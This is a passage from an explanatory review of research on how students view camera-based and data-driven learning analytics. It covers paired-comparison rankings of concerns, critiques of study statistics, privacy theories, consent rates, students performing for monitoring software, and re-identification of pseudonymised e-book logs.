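The strengths come from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning paired comparisons into a scale. It is common in sport, where the pairs are matches. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), a different Han, describe it in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Every option has a positive number, its strength, and the chance that one option beats another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths:

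P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

A computer can find the strengths by first setting them all equal, which would mean that each option wins half its comparisons. Autonomy won far more than half, so the computer raises its strength, and fairness won fewer than half, so the computer lowers its strength. It keeps adjusting until the predicted number of wins for each option matches the actual number.

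Only the ratios between the six strengths affect the predictions, so making all six ten times larger would change nothing, and researchers need a convention to fix the scale. *Alternative ranking measures to predict international football results* (2024) suggests making the strengths add up to one. The six strengths for the students' concerns are scaled this way (0.39 + 0.27 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 1).

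With these strengths, anyone can work out the predicted result of each pairing:

- Autonomy beats privacy in 0.39 / (0.39 + 0.27) = 59% of comparisons.
- Autonomy beats fairness in 0.39 / (0.39 + 0.08) = 83%.
- Privacy beats transparency in 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.09) = 75%.
- Accuracy beats fairness in 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.08) = 50%, a tie.

Han and colleagues misread this scale. They treat autonomy's score of 0.39 as its probability of winning a comparison, and conclude that no concern completely overshadows the others because the highest figure is only 39%. But each comparison has one winner and one loser, so the six win rates must average 50%, and the highest cannot be below that. Students chose autonomy in 78% of its comparisons, and the model's predicted rates for autonomy against the other five concerns (59%, 81%, 81%, 83% and 83%) also average 78%.

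In the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to choices among more than two options, the 0.39 is the predicted chance that a student who saw all six concerns at once would pick autonomy as the most worrying. The chance would be 0.17 for each concern if students had no preference. Students did not make this choice in the experiment, and the prediction assumes that extra options do not change the odds between any two. That assumption is doubtful here because the statements on autonomy and privacy are both about students' control, so in a list of six they might split the votes of students who care about control.

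The numbers, read correctly, support the researchers' main finding more strongly than they realised. In the model, autonomy and privacy each rank above any one of the other four concerns in at least three-quarters of comparisons.

The order of the top two concerns, autonomy and privacy, is less certain. If 59% of the 132 students chose autonomy over privacy when they compared the two directly, the split was about 78 to 54. Even if students in general were equally divided, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 5% of the time. Privacy was slightly ahead in the earlier ratings, so it is safer to call the two concerns nearly equal.

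Autonomy's strength is almost five times that of fairness, which means that students choose autonomy about five times as often when the two are paired, not that they worry about it five times as much. As Cattelan (2012) points out in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, two people can make identical choices even if one likes all the options and the other dislikes them all. The separate ratings show that students were concerned about both autonomy and privacy, not just less relaxed about them than about fairness.

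The model also assumes that all the options fit on a single scale. It describes the 15 possible pairs of the six concerns with only five independent numbers, and it cannot represent choices that go round in a circle. A student could reasonably worry more about privacy than accuracy, more about accuracy than autonomy, and yet more about autonomy than privacy, depending on what each pair brings to mind. Han and colleagues do not report whether their data showed such patterns.

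The basic model treats all 1,980 choices as independent, although each student made 15 of them. Cattelan reviews newer versions that allow for links between one person's answers. Han and colleagues give no margins of error for the strengths, so it is hard to say how much the four lower-ranked concerns really differ. The basic model also cannot show whether students disagree. If 59% of choices favour autonomy over privacy, most students may be torn between them, or there may be two camps with firm, opposite views. A university would want to know which, because a single default setting could suit torn students but not opposed camps.

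### How far the results can be trusted

Every student watched the two videos without sensing before the others. The researchers probably had little choice, because a student who had just heard about eye tracking might assume that the next system used it too. But the order may have affected the ratings, because by the third video students may have been tired, or have guessed that the study was about surveillance and answered accordingly. Showing different videos to different groups would have avoided the problem but required more participants. The comparisons between gaze and face and between hint and teacher are more reliable, because the researchers shuffled the order within each block of videos.

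The videos without sensing also never explained how the software detected that a student was struggling. Students may have assumed that it timed them, or not thought about it. The experiment therefore compares an unexplained system with one that uses a camera, whereas a university would be choosing between activity data and a camera. Three of the 12 statements also referred to the system observing the student's progress, even after videos that hadn't mentioned this, so the baseline ratings may already include some discomfort about monitoring. A better comparison would add a video in which the software tells the student that it is timing each step.

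An experiment on ordinary learning analytics gives some idea of what such a video might show. Sepp (2025), in *Towards More Transparency in Learning Analytics*, randomly gave 187 students at an Australian university one of three statements about data collection at an invented university. One was vague, another listed the details in text, and the third gave the same details as icons, like a nutrition label. Students who saw either detailed version were better informed about what the university collected, but no more or less accepting of it. This suggests that Han and colleagues' students reacted to the camera, and not just to an explanation of how the software worked. This evidence is indirect, though, because all of Sepp's students knew that the university collected data, and none had to imagine the software interrupting their work.

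The statistical tests are also flawed. Han and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares two separate groups of people by ranking all their answers together. *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research* recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test when the same people answer twice. The researchers also counted each student several times. With 132 students in each group, the Mann–Whitney statistic could be at most 17,424, the product of the two group sizes, but the paper reports 101,653 for efficiency. That is possible only if the test treated 264 ratings without sensing and 528 with sensing as though they came from 792 different people.

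Counting one person's answers as if they came from several people can make a result look much more certain than it is. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* gives an example with ten measurements on each of two rats. Treating the measurements as independent produces a p-value below one in a million, while the correct analysis gives 0.287, which is not statistically significant. In *Can You Hear Me Now?*, a study of privacy in phone apps, each participant made four choices, so the researchers used a method that allows for linked answers instead of the Mann–Whitney test.

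The main findings would hold under a better test. Even if each student counted only once in each condition, the increase in anxiety would be more than seven times its standard error, and twice is usually enough to count as significant. Results closer to that threshold are less certain, such as the finding that, without sensing, students thought a hint would be less distracting than a visit from the teacher. A better test might find a 0.1-point difference between gaze tracking and face reading significant, but it would still be too small to show that students meaningfully prefer gaze tracking.

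The ratings of learning also need caution because answers to the six statements about learning were very consistent with one another, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.948 out of a maximum of 1. Psychologists usually welcome this because it suggests that the statements measure one thing, but here that thing may be how much students liked the system. A student who found the camera creepy may have marked the system down on grades and efficiency too, without thinking separately about whether it would help her learn.

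The systems existed only on video. None of the students got a hint that helped them through a difficult step, so they could imagine the discomfort of sensing more easily than its benefits. The researchers note that they recorded only immediate reactions, which might change after a term of using a real system. They add that school pupils, or students in countries with more collectivist cultures or different laws, might rank the concerns differently.

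The ranking has another limitation that a larger sample would not remove. Han and colleagues conclude that autonomy and privacy outweighed the learning benefits that students saw in the technology. But the students compared a worry about privacy with a worry that the technology would not help them learn, rather than with a learning benefit. A student who already expects the software to be useless may not be very worried by that, and one who plans to opt out has no reason to be. Either might still accept a camera that reliably raised her marks.

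Researchers can measure what people would give up with a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose between options that each combine several features. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) applied this method to 11 ethical principles, including privacy, autonomy and beneficence. Participants chose between two AI systems in medicine, bank lending or education. A version for sensing could ask students to choose between a tutor that uses a webcam and raises the average mark by five points, and one that uses only clicks and raises it by two. Researchers could vary the marks and sensors over many such choices to estimate how large a gain students would want before they turned the camera on.

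## Which data learners will share, with whom and for what

According to the privacy calculus, people disclose information when they expect to gain more than they risk. Soffer and Cohen (2024), in *Privacy versus pedagogy*, trace the theory to a 1977 paper by Laufer and Wolfe. An experiment that offered students higher marks for turning on a webcam, for example, would treat privacy as something people trade. The theory's main rival is contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's idea of privacy as the appropriate flow of information.

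### The stuck student under each theory

A student who has spent six minutes on one step of a mathematics problem may get a hint sooner if she turns on her webcam. If a well-timed hint saves her five minutes and a mistaken one wastes one minute, a detector that is right about a third of the time, as the one in the biology tutor Guru was, saves her an average of one minute per hint (⅓ × 5 − ⅔ × 1). She has to weigh that minute against the chance that her teacher will see the label "frustrated", or that the company will keep the video. A less accurate detector would save her less time for the same privacy risk, so accuracy matters to privacy as well as to learning.

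The privacy calculus predicts that students will share more data when they see a larger benefit and less when they see a larger risk. This is hard to refute, because a researcher can count almost anything a student dislikes about a system as a risk. The calculus also assumes that students can estimate the odds of benefit and harm, but few know how often a detector is wrong.

Contextual integrity starts from the flow of information. *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (2016) uses a university as its example and breaks each flow into the people involved (sender, recipient and subject), the kind of information, and the condition under which it moves. Set out in this way, the stuck student's raised hand and a software alert look like this:

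| Part of the flow | She raises her hand | Software reads her face and alerts the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The student | The student |
| Sender | The student | The software |
| Recipient | Her teacher | Her teacher, and perhaps the company |
| Information | She is stuck on this step | She looks frustrated |
| Condition | She decides to tell | A score passes a threshold |

The 2016 paper lists some possible conditions for sharing a student's information at a university. The sender might tell the student, ask her permission, or pass the information on only if she is performing below a certain standard. An alert sent without her knowledge meets only the last of these conditions. Asking her first would change one row of the table, and could make the alert acceptable with the same recipient and information.

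Privacy calculus and contextual integrity disagree most when a disclosure would help the student but break a norm. A lecturer who read a student's medical file might well teach her better, and under privacy calculus a large enough improvement could justify the disclosure. Under contextual integrity the improvement is not enough, because lecturers do not normally see their students' medical files.

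### Platform logs, cameras and faces

Early evidence in *Divulging personal information within learning analytics systems* fits the privacy calculus. Ifenthaler and Schumacher (2015) presented 330 university students with learning analytics systems and found that the students' willingness to share data was related to the benefits they expected and to their awareness of control over their data.

Students' willingness to share data depended heavily on the kind of data in a survey of 333 students that the same researchers published in 2016. *Eliciting students' preferences for the use of their data for learning analytics*, by Korir, Slade and colleagues, reports that 84% would share the courses they were enrolled in, but only 8% would share medical data and 9% their "online user path". The 9% figure suggests that students who dislike cameras may not accept activity data either, but "online user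 path" is vague, and some students may have taken it to include other websites they visited.

Korir and colleagues' study suggests that many students accept a record of what they do on a learning platform. They asked 447 students in the UK whether they would share data about themselves, such as age and gender, data about their activity on the platform, both or neither. In their comments, students who held something back most often said that personal details were unnecessary or should stay private. One wrote, "Information about what I do on my university's learning platform is ok though." Another disagreed, wanting to be able to download course materials late without feeling judged.

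In a Croatian survey, Jagačić, Kadoić and Gusić Munđar (*Students’ Perceptions of the Ethical Aspects of Learning Analytics*, 2024) asked 295 students how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, with their university storing eight kinds of data, including data from cameras, and using them for learning analytics. The middle column below combines answers of 4 and 5.

| Data the university would store | Average | Agree | Strongly disagree |
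|---|---|---|---|
| Activity on the learning platform | 2.83 | 34% | 20% |
| Activity on university-owned computers | 2.67 | 29% | 30% |
| Activity in other university systems | 2.39 | 19% | 32% |
| Activity on the student's own computer during an exam | 2.29 | 19% | 40% |
| Recordings from cameras around the university | 2.24 | 18% | 41% |
| Recordings from classroom cameras | 2.16 | 14% | 43% |
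| Browsing history on the university network | 1.79 | 8% | 61% |
| Content of emails | 1.75 | 8% | 63% |

Every average is below the midpoint of 3, even for ordinary platform logs. Students objected less to classroom cameras than to the university reading their emails, which supports the earlier point that text can reveal more than a glance. The order fits contextual integrity fairly well, since students were most tolerant of systems the university provides for study and least tolerant about emails and browsing, which are partly private. They also minded having their activity recorded less on a university computer than on their own computer in an exam.

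The question about classroom cameras mentioned recordings but not software that infers attention or emotion from them. Students who tolerate a stored lecture video might still refuse to let software label them "frustrated". The sample was also unusual, since two-thirds of the students were studying informatics.

Students' answers also depended on the options they were given. When Jagačić and colleagues asked which data was the most sensitive and offered only demographic data, academic data and activity on the learning platform, 47% chose platform activity. But when the list included emails and cameras, platform activity was the data students least minded the university storing. A university could therefore make platform tracking look controversial or harmless by choosing what to list beside it.

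*A decade later*, the video study mentioned earlier, also showed every participant three kinds of system that use data differently. A descriptive system reports what a student has done, a predictive one forecasts how she will do, and a prescriptive one recommends what to do next. The stuck student might see, respectively, a chart of her time on each step, an estimate of her chance of failing the course, and a suggestion to reread an example. Participants liked the predictive system least, perhaps because a forecast of failure is a judgment that gives the student no help. Their willingness to share data was low overall, not only for gaze tracking and emotion detection.

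Participants who felt more in control also accepted the systems more, as advocates of learner-controlled sensing would expect. But this is a correlation, and people who already like a system may feel more in control of it.

### Who receives the data

Students distinguish between recipients within a university, which a single question about "the university" would miss. Soffer and Cohen surveyed 1,014 students at three Israeli institutions in March 2020 and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how important it was for various people to have access to their data. Instructors averaged 2.87, teaching assistants 2.72, researchers 2.52, university management 2.13, the registration department 2.12 and librarians 1.82. Even the instructors' average was below the midpoint of 3, so a university could not treat these results as permission to give instructors all of students' data.

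In interviews, students recorded with sensors were similarly more willing to share their data within their class than outside it. All 20 nursing students interviewed by Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues would share their data for educational purposes if nobody outside their class could identify them. Half thought the data would be useful only to the students it came from, while the others saw some value in learning from each other's recordings. In *FATE in MMLA* (2024), another interview study of multimodal learning analytics, only six students thought it appropriate for other classes to have access, and three thought that administrators needed it. One student would let a few teaching staff see the video and hear the audio, and give everyone else anonymised charts.

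Students may also want to keep some data from their classmates. Ifenthaler and Schumacher point out that learners compete, so a student who does badly may not want the others to know.

In *Data sharing in learning analytics*, Longin, Briceno and Poquet (2025) had 60 university students rate eight scenarios, according to the Technical University of Munich's summary, *How context and social factors influence learners' willingness to share their data*. The scenarios covered every combination of two kinds of data (how learners work, such as click patterns, or their results, such as grades), two recipients (a government or a company) and two purposes (helping the individual learner or a collective benefit, such as research).

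The students were least willing to share their data when a government would receive it for a collective benefit. They preferred sharing with companies to sharing with governments, the opposite of what studies of health data have found. The more they trusted a recipient, the more acceptable they found the sharing. It made little difference whether the data were clicks or grades. This is consistent with the Croatian survey, because clicks and grades are both ordinary study data and less personal than emails or faces.

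Each student rated the scenarios alone, then agreed a rating in a group, then rated them alone again. Ratings fell during the discussion and stayed lower afterwards. Students may have heard about risks that had not occurred to them, gone along with the most worried person in the group, or become stricter on a second look. All 60 took part in a discussion, so there was no comparison group. The result still matters for the other studies, because nearly all of them question people alone, online and once. Their students might have accepted less if they had talked to classmates first.

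### What students want in return

Soffer and Cohen also found that students' willingness to share data depended on the benefit. Students were most willing to share it for feedback on assignments (an average of 3.68 out of 5), followed by recommendations on how to improve and pass the course (3.46) and extra learning materials (3.40). On average, they were unwilling to share it for suggestions of fellow students to study with (2.19). Overall, 68% of the students were willing to share data for teaching purposes, but 51% thought their institution should not have full access to their academic data.

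The strongest predictor of students' willingness to share data was how well they thought their institution managed personal information (a standardised coefficient of 0.31), followed by their sense of security (0.22). Knowledge of privacy law and past experience of privacy abuse predicted almost nothing. Together, all the factors explained about a quarter of the variation between students.

Older students were slightly less willing to share. The effect of worrying about misuse is unclear. When analysed alone, worry went with less willingness, as the theory predicts, but its coefficient was positive in the combined analysis. In their discussion, Soffer and Cohen report only the expected direction.

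Correlations like these cannot show whether students weigh benefits against risks. Korir and colleagues tested this more directly by randomly assigning their 447 students to read about the risks of learning analytics, the benefits, both or neither. The risk text warned that the institution would monitor students and combine its records into a profile linked to each student. The benefit text promised personalised support and recommended materials. Students chose which data to share before and after reading.

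Under the simple version of the calculus, the first text should have reduced sharing and the second increased it. The averages moved slightly in those directions, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. All the students, including those who read neither text, had seen a sample dashboard with its recommendations, so they may already have known about the benefits. A paragraph of text may also be too weak to change students' minds.

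Korir and colleagues sorted students' written reasons into 238 supportive remarks and 247 hesitant ones. Only nine of the supportive remarks described a trade-off, such as benefits that outweighed the risks. In 37, students said that the data were sufficient or appropriate for the purpose. These students were talking about what a university should need to know. That is closer to contextual integrity than to a trade-off, although people may weigh risks and benefits without saying so.

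### Three-quarters said yes

The best-known figure in favour of data collection comes from a 2019 study by Slade, Prinsloo and Khalil. Korir and colleagues report that 74% of its 215 participants were comfortable with having their personal data collected in exchange for benefits such as personalised support. In Han and colleagues' 2026 experiment, by contrast, students rated their discomfort with gaze and emotion sensing above 4 out of 5. Both results could be right without students having turned against technology, because the studies asked about different kinds of data collection.

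But the same person could give both answers. Most students probably take "personal data" to mean grades, clicks and contact details, and the Croatian students' views varied widely with the type of data, so even the 74% did not necessarily agree to cameras.

Students were also promised a benefit in the 2019 question, while those who watched the 2026 videos had to judge whether the help was any good, and many expected it to make learning harder. The privacy calculus predicts that a student who values privacy equally in both cases would say yes to the first and no to the second. The 2019 wording, "in exchange for", also suggests a deal that a student can turn down, whereas nobody in the videos could decline the hint or the teacher's visit.

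Finally, the 2019 question asked about collecting data, while the students in the videos were also reacting to help they had not asked for.

Attitudes may also have hardened between 2019 and 2026, and the two studies asked different people. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking one group of students both questions, and by offering some of them the webcam with a stated benefit and a way to refuse. Until then, a university that cites the 74% to support emotion detection is using it for something the participants were not asked about.

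### Groups that averages hide

Han and colleagues' results could not show whether individual students have mixed feelings about sensing or whether some favour it and others oppose it. A German survey partly answers this question for ordinary learning analytics. *Exploring Student Expectations and Confidence in Learning Analytics* (Asatryan, Neugebauer and colleagues, 2026) used answers that 553 students at a university gave in class in 2022 and 2023. The students rated 12 statements from 1 to 7, first for what they would ideally like and then for what they expected to happen. Five statements concerned data protection, such as whether the university would ask for consent before using identifiable data, and seven concerned what the analytics would do.

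A clustering program then sorted the students into four groups, putting those with similar answers together. The table gives each group's average scores and the name the researchers chose for it.

| Group | Wants data protection | Expects it | Wants learning analytics | Expects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 6.34 | 6.14 | 6.01 | 5.64 |
| Realists | 6.34 | 4.95 | 5.76 | 3.73 |
| Cautious | 6.19 | 5.64 | 3.68 | 3.75 |
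| Indifferent | 3.55 | 4.02 | 4.24 | 3.91 |

Enthusiasts and cautious students want data protection almost equally. They disagree about whether the analytics are worth having, so better security would not by itself win over the cautious group. Realists want both the analytics and the protection but doubt that the university will deliver them. Evidence that it keeps its promises might matter more to them than further promises. Among computer science and engineering students, about 40% were enthusiasts and 20% were cautious.

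Students may not really fall into four types, because a clustering program will divide any set of answers into groups, even if the students differ only by degree. The questionnaire also didn't mention cameras. Students' expectations were noticeably lower for the statement that teaching staff would be obliged to help if the data showed a student at risk of failing than for any other statement. Students who doubt that their teachers will act on an alert have little reason to let the software send one.

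Some students have more to lose than others if an AI makes a wrong inference about them. In *Perceived Risks and Benefits of Disclosing ADHD to AI-based Educational Technologies*, Pierrès, Darvishy and Christen (2025) interviewed 20 students with ADHD at universities in German-speaking Switzerland. The interviews covered two hypothetical uses of AI: an early-warning system that predicts from clicks and past grades who may fail or drop out, and a tutor that could help with planning, studying and editing.

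Most of the students preferred the tutor. They particularly liked its help with managing time, and five said they or others could ask it questions they would not dare to ask in front of a class or lecturer. Twelve of the 20 thought the early-warning system's predictions could be inaccurate, and six said ADHD itself might distort the predictions. One student, who does everything at the last second, expected a stream of warnings about exercises she had not yet started. "That would stress me out even more," she said.

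Pierrès and colleagues connect this with Culnan and Armstrong's 1999 argument that people are less likely to find data collection invasive if it takes place within an existing relationship, if they can control how the data is used later, if the information is relevant, and if they believe it will lead to reliable conclusions about them. A student who expects software to mistake her working habits for failure may resent even the collection of her clicks.

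Lecturers were the most controversial recipients. Seven students feared that a lecturer who saw a warning would stereotype the student and mark her unfairly. The Israeli students had put instructors at the top of their list. Both groups may be thinking of the fact that lecturers are best placed to help and also give the marks, but students who have reason to expect prejudice give more weight to the marks. Many of the Swiss students were more comfortable with faculty staff, who they imagined would use anonymous data to improve courses.

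Two of the 20 students stressed that they wanted to decide which lecturers got access. One compared this with how universities handle extra time in exams, where lecturers learn about the arrangement but not the diagnosis, and the student chooses whom to tell more. Eight students wanted to decide whether to use an early-warning system at all, who could see the results and whether to follow its advice.

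The students were open to some disclosure. Thirteen would tell an early-warning system about their ADHD to improve its predictions or support, and 14 would tell a tutor, mainly to get more suitable help. Nine would accept being named in an early-warning system because otherwise nobody could support them. The students also liked a version that would lead the university to change a course in which many students were struggling, because it did not single anyone out.

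### Teachers, parents and pupils

Teachers receive the alerts, but researchers seldom ask what teachers want from them. Yamamoto Ravenor (2023), in *AI-Based Facial Emotion Recognition Solutions for Education*, notes that "teacher" appears less than a ninth as often as "student" in a long-running book series on AI in education. Her paper is a theoretical analysis, with no data on how many teachers share her view.

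She argues that teachers could do little with much of what a face-reading system would send them. A student whose parents have gone bankrupt may look miserable in a course on banking but be more eager than ever to learn. Software cannot tell that misery from frustration with the lesson, and most teachers are not trained to treat it. Teachers who know their students well can often read their faces without software, and those who don't can ask, though students are free not to answer. In terms of contextual integrity, a face-reading system would give teachers information that falls outside their role and take away students' option of keeping quiet.

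Some teachers do want alerts, as the classroom studies cited by Nagashima and colleagues found.

Parents appear less often in the research. In *Would You Want an AI Tutor?*, Fuligni, Dominguez Figaredo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 38 published studies of how people view AI chatbots and tutors in education. Students took part in 82% of the studies and teachers in 32%, but parents and school administrators took part in none. Students' views were more often positive (56%), and teachers' more often negative (52%). Fuligni and colleagues also held focus groups with 27 university teachers and 24 parents of schoolchildren to try out a framework for deciding whether to adopt such tools. Neither the review nor the focus groups covered cameras, so they can't show how many parents would accept a camera.

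The surveys of willingness to share described above asked students in higher education or, in a few cases, further education. Korir and colleagues recruited only people aged 18 to 25, and the average age in the Israeli survey was almost 30. Younger students in the Israeli survey were slightly more willing to share, but a trend among adults is a poor guide to how pupils of 14 would respond. Pupils also have less say over the technology they use, and their parents may see the results. A pupil might not mind her teacher knowing that she was stuck, but mind very much if the software sent that information to her mother.

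Pupils' public comments have been more about chatbots than sensing. Fuligni and colleagues report that *The New York Times* invited students to comment on Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education charity Khan Academy. Some worried about losing human contact or relying on the tutor too much, while others liked its range of knowledge and constant availability. These students chose to comment on a newspaper's website, so they are not a representative sample.

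Schools often adopt these tools before anyone asks students what data they are willing to share. In 2024 New York City's schools withdrew a $1.9 million proposal for an AI reading tutor called Amira after the city's comptroller, its chief financial officer, cited unresolved concerns about student privacy. By then, more than 46,000 students in 162 schools had reportedly used the tutor.

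## Do learners act as they say, and does being watched change them?

Most of the evidence on what learners will accept comes from people judging systems they have never used, and it can make them seem more or less accepting than they would be in practice. A student who says a wristband would make her anxious may put one on and soon forget it. Another may agree to share her data and then leave a textbook open on her screen so that the record shows her studying. Opinions also shift, as they did in *Data sharing in learning analytics* when students talked to one another.

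### Wanting consent without reading the form

The privacy paradox is the gap between how much people say they care about privacy and how little they do to protect it. Tsai, Whitelock-Wainwright and Gašević (2020), in *The privacy paradox and its implications for learning analytics*, looked for it at a British university that had not yet formally introduced learning analytics. They surveyed 674 students and held group discussions with 26. In the survey, 73% strongly agreed that the university should ideally ask for consent before outside companies analysed their educational data, but only 46% strongly agreed that it would actually do so.

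In the discussions, most students remembered agreeing to the university's use of their data when they enrolled, though some only assumed they had. None could recall any details of what they had agreed to, and only one had read the whole policy. Another student said, "Unless some issues arise we might check."

Tsai and colleagues attribute this mainly to unequal information. The university knows what data it collects and who sees it, while students would have to read a long document to find out, just when they want to finish enrolling. Because they trust the university, they do not read it, so they know too little to judge whether a particular use of their data is reasonable or to give informed consent to it.

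Some students also felt they had no choice, because refusing would have meant giving up their place. This makes their behaviour less paradoxical, since a student who ticks a compulsory box has not acted against her beliefs. Reading the policy first would have taken time and changed nothing for her.

Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that their study is also weak evidence about behaviour. They relied on what students remembered doing, and they ran the survey and the discussions separately, so they could not check whether the students who most wanted to be asked were the ones who had skipped the policy. Only about 10% of invited students answered the survey, and those may have been the ones who cared most about privacy.

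### How many agree when they can refuse

Sign-up rates show what students do when refusing has few consequences for them. In the Monash nursing classes, the share of enrolled students who agreed to the sensors fell from 57% in 2021 to 39% in 2022. The course, lesson and senior teachers were the same, but the researchers asked students differently. In 2021 they handed out printed forms. In 2022 they first sent an online form and a video to look at before class, and many students don't look at material sent before class.

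One teacher thought that the 2022 students might also have been more burnt out. A member of the research team noticed that detailed explanations of the technology led fewer students to take part, while very simple ones led several to withdraw later. Both rates may understate students' willingness, because they are shares of everyone enrolled, including some students who may never have had to decide. Each class of 10 to 15 had only eight nursing roles.

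The consent rate can be far lower. *Pilot Study on Student Public Opinion Regarding GAI* (2026) reports that only three students, about 4% of the class, agreed to let researchers use their answers to a classroom survey about generative AI. Based on earlier work, the researchers had expected nine or ten to agree. They had changed the timing of the request to reduce pressure on students, and they suspect that this made the difference. If so, some of the agreement in other studies may come from students who find it awkward to refuse, though three students are too few to establish that.

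Most students may not answer at all. Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Disparities in Students’ Propensity to Consent to Learning Analytics*, emailed 4,000 students at the University of Michigan to ask whether they would let the university use their data for learning analytics. Half of the emails asked whether students would opt in, and half whether they would opt out. The question was hypothetical, but the answers show what each rule would have done if it had been real:

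| | Opt-in wording | Opt-out wording |
|---|---|---|
| Students emailed | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Would agree | 101 | 96 |
| Would refuse | 28 | 47 |
| Did not answer | 1,871 | 1,857 |
| Share of students whose data the university could use | 5% | 98% |

Among the students who answered, 72% agreed, but more than nine in ten students did not answer, so the default would have decided for them under either an opt-in or an opt-out rule. A university that reported 98% participation under an opt-out rule would mostly be counting students who did not open or answer an email.

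Li and colleagues report no significant difference in agreement between the two wordings (p = 0.39), but their counts give a p-value of about 0.04, so the decimal point may be misplaced. Agreement does seem to have been lower with the opt-out wording (67% against 78%). Confusion may partly explain this, because "yes" in that email meant refusing, and one student said afterwards that they had thought it meant agreeing.

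About 4% of the Black students who received the email answered it, compared with 9% of the White students. Among those who answered, the researchers found no link between ethnicity and agreeing. Under a real opt-in rule, Black students would therefore have been scarce in the data mainly because few of them replied, not because those who replied refused.

### After wearing the sensors

Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues interviewed 20 of the Monash nursing students after they had worn a microphone, wristband and position tag in their 2021 classes, and 18 said that wearing them was fine. In a larger survey of the participants, comfort averaged about 6.2 out of 7.

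Three of the interviewees had felt self-conscious, nervous or stressed about the monitoring at first, but once the simulation began, students concentrated on their patients. "I didn't notice them," one said of the sensors. All four senior teachers also found the set-up less intrusive than they had feared, although two thought the equipment had been uncomfortable for some students.

These answers are far more favourable than those in video studies such as *A decade later*, where people were reluctant to share gaze or emotion data. Experience may explain part of the difference, since people can misjudge how much something will bother them. But the nursing students had already agreed to take part, and the interviewees had volunteered again, so the students most opposed to sensors were probably missing. Nurses are also used to carrying equipment, and the university already filmed these simulations.

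The 2021 sensors also did not trigger any response during the lesson, such as a hint to a student or an alert to a teacher that a student looked frustrated. The interviews therefore show that volunteers can get used to wearing a device, but not that they would get used to software that assesses them and acts on the result.

Later interviews suggest that being judged matters more than being watched. In 2023 the teachers asked for an opt-out system, so the researchers recorded every student's position and voice and, straight after the session, deleted the data of those who opted out. Teachers showed each team charts of its movements and conversations. In *FATE in MMLA*, 14 students discussed the charts about a week later, and eight thought using them for marking would be unfair.

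Several students worried about who might see the data. One wondered what would happen if a future employer looked at their performance. Another feared that someone could use their face and voice to make an AI imitation of them. A third remembered a class in which students had criticised videos of earlier students, and worried that the same could happen to them. The interviewers had asked directly about misuse, which probably brought out more worries than students would have raised unprompted. Even so, these students still had concerns after using the system, and getting used to a microphone would not remove them.

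### Performing for the software

People often behave differently when they know someone is watching. The clearest behavioural evidence comes from outside education. After the public learned about mass online surveillance by the US government, traffic to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive subjects fell significantly. Researchers call this a chilling effect, because people gave up lawful reading to avoid leaving a record of it.

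Students report something similar. According to the review *Smart technology in the classroom* (2020), all the students in a survey by Dawson thought institutional surveillance influenced their browsing, the range of topics they covered and their writing style. Students who did not know exactly what their institution monitored also regulated themselves heavily, so keeping the details vague may not prevent the effect. These findings rely on what students said about themselves, and their writing was not measured.

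In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Han, Coghlan and colleagues (2024) explored how students might react to cameras in class by asking university students and recent graduates in Australia and China to finish a story. Each participant read an opening about a student in a lecture, in group work or on a course where AI evaluated and predicted performance, then wrote what happened next. People may find it easier to admit awkward behaviour when they attribute it to a character. The researchers collected 71 stories and analysed the 65 complete ones.

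In many of the stories, students perform for the software. One character looks confident during a difficult explanation and plans to work it out at home, where the system can't detect his struggle. Another, Charlie, finds that he can look engaged by turning pages and talking without meaning anything, and that his classmates are doing the same. Charlie's author quotes Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Critics of Nanjing University's heads-up rate expected much the same.

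Other characters exaggerate their difficulties. One plays up his weaknesses so that the software will send the teacher to him. Another gets his classmates to look extremely bored so that a lecturer who only reads out slides will improve, and a third behaves badly so that the system will predict failure and he can drop algebra. A few resist openly, and one walks to the front of the room and unplugs the system. Some students in the 2026 video experiment also wrote that they would act attentive or stay away from class.

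These effects could reinforce each other. *Students' Perceptions* (Han, Nawaz and colleagues, 2025), drawing on all 71 participants' responses, found that the imagined effects on learners' autonomy, their relationships and the learning environment interacted. For example, a student who trusts the software to notice that he is stuck may stop asking the teacher for help. If he also hides his confusion from the camera, neither the software nor the teacher will know he is stuck.

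Stories can show which reactions people find plausible, but not how common those reactions would be. Han and colleagues also treat the stories only as things that might happen. They acknowledge that words such as "monitoring" in the story openings may have suggested a certain kind of plot. Uneventful outcomes, such as a student learning some algebra in a monitored lecture, may also be underrepresented because they are less interesting to write about.

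### Four minutes that identify a pupil

Learners may also change their behaviour because outside researchers can see their learning records. Schools and companies sometimes share these records, usually after replacing names with codes (pseudonymisation). In *The Third-Party Access Effect*, Ito, Hsu and Ogata (2026) tested how well this protects learners, how learners react when told the result, and how their reactions could affect research.

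The first test used unicity, the share of people in a dataset whom a few known facts are enough to single out. In this invented example, four pupils have used an e-book system at these times:

| Code | Times at which the pupil used the system |
|---|---|
| 101 | Mon 09:02, Mon 09:03, Tue 20:15 |
| 102 | Mon 09:02, Tue 20:15, Wed 21:40 |
| 103 | Mon 09:02, Mon 09:03, Wed 21:40 |
| 104 | Mon 09:02, Mon 09:03, Thu 18:30 |

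A computer picks two of each pupil's times at random and counts how many pupils in the table have both. Suppose it picks Monday 09:03 and Tuesday 20:15 for pupil 101. No other pupil has both, so 101 is unique. For 102 it picks Monday 09:02 and Wednesday 21:40, which 103 also has. For 103 it picks the two Monday times, which 101 and 104 also have. For 104 it picks Monday 09:03 and Thursday 18:30, which nobody else has. Two of the four pupils are unique, so the unicity is 0.5. Ito and colleagues repeated the calculation with different random choices and averaged the results.

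They applied it to a semester of records from BookRoll, an e-book system, for 752 pupils at a Japanese secondary school. Anyone who knew four minutes at which a pupil had been using the system could pick out that pupil's records in 91.3% of cases (a unicity of 0.913).

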